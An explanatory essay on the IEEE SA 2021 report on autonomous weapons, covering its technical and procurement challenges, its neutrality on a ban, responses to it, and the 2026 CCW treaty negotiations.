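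A lost link becomes more dangerous as time passes, because the conditions that planners checked may no longer hold. A road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees two hours later. CNA therefore has a separate group of questions about how long a mission lasts and how far the system travels. A commander can limit the danger by setting the weapon to abandon its search after, say, ten minutes without contact, although an enemy who learned of the limit could defeat the weapon with ten minutes of jamming.

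An enemy may also capture the weapon. A loitering munition that lands intact may contain its target library, its maps and the program that recognizes targets. The enemy's engineers can study these to learn which shapes or signals trigger an attack, then disguise their own vehicles or make something else resemble a target. One lost munition could therefore make every other munition of the same type less reliable.

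The records investigators need to hold people accountable would also be valuable to an enemy. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system records its sensor readings, the commands it receives, the versions of its algorithms and the identities of its operators, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Designers can encrypt these records or have the system erase them after capture, but erasing them also destroys the evidence. When a munition explodes, the records on board are lost, and CNA accepts that it may be impossible to require such logs of disposable systems. Sending records over the communications link during flight would help if the link holds.

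### Data and the purchasing contract

Poor data can make a weapon fail in ways that its tests miss. Image-recognition programs often work less well for some groups of people than for others. In a test set of 1,000 pictures, for example, 50 might show people from a region that the developers neglected. If the program gets ten of those 50 wrong, the errors add one percentage point to the overall error rate, and a buyer who looks only at the total may not notice. If the test set has no pictures from that region, the problem will not appear at all.

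More detailed data would help testers find such gaps, but Conn and colleagues note that collecting it takes time and money. Armed forces also have trouble collecting pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles or of civilians in a country they have never entered. CNA therefore asks whether anyone has validated the training data against the place where the system will operate. Buyers can ask this only if they know where that will be, and they often sign the contract years before the operation.

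Defense ministries like to fix requirements early so that suppliers know what to build and courts can enforce the contract. This works reasonably well for a tank's armor, but with a recognition program, the list of targets, the enemy's disguises and the likely battlefield may all change before delivery. A supplier can then fully meet the contract with a program that is already out of date, and the ministry may have to pay again to change it.

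CNA's approach could worsen this, since it turns ethical principles into contract terms that someone has to write at the start. But leaving the terms vague would let a supplier call almost anything "responsible". A better contract would probably specify the process as well as the product. It could give the ministry access to the training data and test tools, and require a new evaluation after each significant update at a price agreed in advance. Without that access, an army would have to rely on the supplier to retest an updated weapon.

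### Civilian robots and police

Much of the technology has civilian origins or uses. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have dropped grenades from camera drones that anyone could buy. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The pledge binds those companies, but it cannot stop customers from mounting guns on the robots.

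Someone who arms a civilian robot takes it outside the conditions its maker tested. A delivery robot's navigation software may have an excellent record of avoiding pedestrians, but that record is not evidence that the software can tell a soldier from a shopkeeper. The *IEEE Spectrum* article predicts that autonomous weapons will develop in small steps, and suggests asking of each new capability whether society would want a weapon that had it. This is difficult with civilian technology because the capability may be on sale to the public before anyone thinks to ask.

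Police use raises a different legal problem. In war, a soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, so a weapon that correctly recognized enemy tanks could in principle have a lawful use. Police officers work under human rights law, which, as Human Rights Watch explained in 2025, allows force only if it is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect human life. Even perfectly accurate recognition of a wanted person's face would not show whether that person was about to kill someone or could be persuaded to surrender. Human Rights Watch doubts that autonomous systems could meet these conditions, partly because of the limits of current technology.

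Supporters of police robots can reply that a robot has no life to defend, so officers who send one in can safely wait. That is a good argument for using robots to look, talk or deliver a phone. It is a weaker argument for arming them, since an officer who is out of danger also has less reason to shoot.

In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman who had killed five officers, using a bomb-disposal robot to carry explosives to him and then detonating them. Officers controlled the robot, so it was not an autonomous weapon. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that would have let police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

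## Why the report takes no position on a ban, and how it was received

The report takes no position on whether armies should be able to kill with autonomous weapons at all, a question like the one San Francisco's supervisors had to decide about police robots. IEEE SA had asked its expert group what makes the agreed principles hard to follow, and people can work on that without agreeing on whether the weapons should exist.

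Miracchi and colleagues, who summarize the report's line of thought, mention no reason for leaving the question out. The following case for doing so is therefore a reconstruction:

1. Supporters and opponents of a ban face the same technical questions.
2. Any rule, whether a ban or a set of limits, needs answers to those questions.
3. A standards body keeps its audience by not taking sides.
4. So the group could do the most good by setting out the questions and leaving the ban to others.

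### How well the case holds up

Both sides clearly face the problem of definitions. Canellas and Haga (2016) point out in *Lost in Translation* that since the 1970s the US Navy has had a gun, Phalanx, that can search for, track and shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft by itself. Diplomats who want a ban have to decide whether it covers Phalanx, as do those who want the gun exempted.

A ban would change which questions about testing matter. If states banned every autonomous weapon that targets people, nobody would need to know how often such a weapon mistakes a wounded soldier for an armed one, but inspectors would need to know whether a particular drone can fire without an operator's approval. The report's categories on testing and procurement are mainly useful to governments that expect to own autonomous weapons. Under a partial ban, this would still include most governments with modern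 armed forces, since they would keep their missile defenses and have to test them.

It is less clear that a ban has to wait for technical answers. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons came into wide use. The protocol defines the weapon in a sentence and sets up no inspections. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons also lacks inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining it. Cheating could be even easier with autonomous weapons, because the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which an army could change after an inspection. States could adopt a ban with little more than a good definition, but they would have trouble knowing whether anyone obeyed it.

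The premise about the audience is plausible for IEEE, whose members include employees of armed forces and arms companies. The expert group included a scientist from a maker of military robots. He might not have signed a call for a ban, and procurement officials might not have read one. IEEE's robotics society had taken a similar approach. When its ethics committee started a series of opinion pieces in 2018 with one on autonomous weapons, Righetti et al. promised readers "an objective and balanced treatment".

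But the Red Cross took a side in the same month that the IEEE SA report came out, and its definition of autonomous weapons is still the usual one, even among writers who reject its conclusions. This shows that an organization can take a side and keep its audience, at least if it has the standing of the Red Cross, which has a formal role in war under the Geneva Conventions and deals with armies constantly. IEEE has neither advantage. Staying neutral can also lose readers, because campaigners who think the weapons are wrong have limited use for a list of obstacles to using them well.

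Miracchi and colleagues suggest a better argument for taking no position, though they don't apply it to the report. They thought the debate over whether the weapons are intrinsically evil had become "increasingly metaphysical", while roboticists could still contribute to the legal debate. An engineer knows more than a diplomat about whether test results from clear weather apply in fog, but has no special knowledge of whether it is wrong for a machine to kill. On this view, the group took no position on a ban because the question was outside its members' expertise, and that reason would hold whether or not a position would have put readers off.

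That argument also has a limit, because two members, the diplomat Gill and the arms control scholar Garcia, had expertise on what a ban would involve. They could have assessed whether a ban was workable without judging whether killing by machine is evil.

### Whether neutrality favors the builders

Opponents of the weapons can object that asking how to build and test something responsibly presumes that somebody will build it. Technical standards also help to sell products, and a ministry that hesitates to buy an unfamiliar munition may go ahead once it has passed a recognized test. *Trust or Bust* (2024), a paper on making autonomous weapons systems (AWS) trustworthy, describes the standards that IEEE and similar bodies are developing as "essential for the acceptance of AWS in military contexts". The 2021 report lists much of what such a standard would have to cover, though it is not a standard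 itself.

One reply is that the weapons exist whether or not engineers discuss them. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that favors a treaty, reports that armed forces are already using them in some conflicts. The reply is a good one for Phalanx, which the US Navy would keep even if engineers declined to discuss it. It is weaker for capabilities that no army has fielded, because a recognized test might help bring those weapons about. For those, the 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* article at least leaves refusal open, since it raises the possibility of acting to prevent a weapon that society does not want.

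Unsolved problems can also support the case for a ban. If nobody can test a weapon that keeps learning in the field, a government may reasonably conclude that it should not be used. An opponent of autonomous weapons could cite most of the report's ten categories as reasons for a ban.

However, a ban that rests on a technical problem may last only as long as the problem does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for a treaty, recounts in Issues in Science and Technology that he came to see the emphasis on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake. If campaigners object that the weapons hit the wrong people, manufacturers can promise more accurate ones. More accurate weapons would not reduce, and would probably increase, another danger Russell has often stressed: that a small group could launch thousands of cheap weapons without needing a soldier to guide each one.

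A munition that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would settle objections based only on its errors, but not the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person. The Red Cross makes an argument of the second kind. According to ICRC (2018), human obligations and responsibilities in the use of force cannot, by definition, pass to machines, and those obligations and responsibilities will ultimately determine where states must set the limits on autonomy.

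The main moral argument for autonomous weapons depends heavily on how well they work. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes the argument that precise and reliable weapons might lead to better respect for the law and less harm to civilians. Test results could confirm or undermine this argument, and could weaken objections about errors, but they can't settle whether killing by machine is wrong in itself.

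The group's neutrality is therefore defensible as a limit on its subject, but it would be misleading as a picture of the whole debate. A reader who knew only the ten categories might think the weapons will become acceptable once engineers have dealt with all ten, when people could still have good reasons not to use them.

### Three other approaches

IEEE had earlier been more willing to give advice. In 2016 it published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft guide to the ethics of AI and autonomous systems, with a chapter on weapons. The chapter urged technical organizations to accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society. It also recommended audit trails, so that investigators could establish who was accountable, and professional codes of ethics that cover work intended to cause harm. It warned that treating the development of autonomous weapons as legitimate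 would set dangerous precedents, and opponents can raise a similar objection to the 2021 report.

This advice was for engineers and their professional societies, who could follow it without waiting for states to agree on a treaty. The chapter also appeared in the 2017 version, but IEEE left it out of the 2019 edition. Two years later, Miracchi and colleagues described the work on weapons as "still under development". So when the expert group met, IEEE's general guide to ethics had nothing specific on autonomous weapons. A list of challenges may have been easier to agree on than a new set of recommendations, though this is a guess.

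The Canberra Working Group set aside the question of whether lethal autonomous weapons are acceptable in 2020, as the IEEE SA group did a year later, but went on to propose principles for developing and using them. These principles are harder to call neutral than the IEEE SA group's list of unsolved problems, which can help either side, because principles for using a weapon well are most useful to people who intend to use it.

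On 12 May 2021, the Red Cross called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and it was still urging both bans in 2026. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies use them, especially where civilians are present. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene or switch them off in time.

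The Red Cross covered much of the same ground as the IEEE SA report. The expert group treated robustness as a problem for engineers, whereas the Red Cross argued that states should prohibit weapons whose behavior users can't adequately predict. Both recognized that conditions can change while a weapon is in use, and the Red Cross called for limits on how long and over what area it operates.

But the Red Cross gave no figures, so the designers of a munition like LOCAAS would still have to work out how large a search area is too large. The Red Cross took a clear side but left such questions open, which supports the premise that limits, at least, need technical answers.

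### Readers and successors

The best-documented responses to the report came from people in or close to IEEE. Miracchi and colleagues worked with the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, which held a one-day symposium on autonomous military systems on 24 May 2021. The speakers included roboticists, historians, lawyers, political scientists and medical ethicists. By November the laboratory's faculty had decided to write a response to the IEEE SA report. They also proposed an international workshop at a major IEEE robotics conference in Philadelphia in May 2022.

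The organizers wanted the workshop to set up working groups to develop ethical guidelines for designers, which a body such as IEEE might turn into a standard for the discipline. The groups would also work on guidelines for users by answering technical questions, such as those about meaningful human control. Government experts could draw on that work when they negotiated confidence-building measures, or perhaps treaties. To keep the task manageable, the organizers suggested concentrating on the kinds of machine that robotics researchers normally study.

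It is unclear how much of the plan they carried out, and IEEE's robotics society does not seem to have adopted the position they hoped for.

*IEEE Spectrum* tried to reach a wider audience with a series on the report, inviting readers to comment until 7 December 2022, about a month after the opening article. That article noted that many of the challenges resemble those in other fields that build autonomous systems, so engineers who had never worked on weapons might have something useful to contribute. IEEE SA does not seem to have published a summary of the comments.

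The clearest sign of the report's influence is a white paper that the IEEE SA Research Group published on 4 October 2024. In its scope statement, the Research Group names the 2021 report and *Ethically Aligned Design* as earlier IEEE SA work that it builds on. The white paper dates *Ethically Aligned Design* to 2019 but links to the 2017 version, which still had the weapons chapter.

IEEE describes the white paper as a framework for decisions at every stage of a system's life, from research and design through purchase and testing to use and review. Its purposes are to identify the technical considerations that legal requirements depend on, inform ethical discussions, and determine who is responsible. Unlike the 2021 report, which sorted its material by type of difficulty, the white paper is organized around the people who make decisions.

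The duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful shows why that can help. The 2021 categories would divide it among human control, legal obligations and operational constraints. Across a lifecycle, it becomes a series of decisions. A designer decides whether the weapon can receive an order to stop, and a buyer decides whether to pay for a link that resists jamming. Testers decide how much interference to try it against, and a commander decides whether to launch when the link may fail. If nobody can stop the weapon in time, investigators then have four decisions to examine. (The example is an illustration and does not come from the white paper.)

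The white paper also deals with a wider subject, "autonomous and intelligent systems", especially in military settings, so it can include the targeting software that a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover. Like the 2021 report, it is meant to inform the ethical debate, and IEEE's summary of it does not mention a ban.

### The treaty talks in 2026

After 2021, diplomacy on autonomous weapons spread beyond the CCW. In 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject, and the Netherlands hosted the first of a series of summits on military AI. SIPRI describes three parallel sets of talks. At a forum reported in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Austria's ambassador Stefan Pehringer called for binding instruments by 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the same deadline.

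The CCW expert group's mandate was also due to expire in 2026, and SIPRI had called the end of that year "a critical juncture". In August the Red Cross published a working paper, ICRC (2026), on what a binding instrument should contain. The expert group adopted its own report in September, after the United States and Russia had weakened the text, according to Løvold (2026). Lex International, an advocacy group that favors a treaty, published that account as *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

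The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating rules. According to Løvold, a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

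Løvold describes how delegates then weakened the text. By Thursday evening they had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room seemed to understand. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

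The Associated Press reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that states will continue the talks for two more years and try to work out a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it pessimistically. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

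The wording Løvold describes concerned whether states would bind themselves, and whether they would write new rules or mostly restate existing law. Better definitions or test methods would probably not have changed Russia's vote. They would matter more if the states that want a treaty negotiated one elsewhere, as Løvold urges, because those states would have to decide what it covers.

Campaigners against landmines sought a treaty outside the CCW in the 1990s. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one, and they had it ready to sign in a little over a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty and would probably stay out of a similar one on autonomous weapons.
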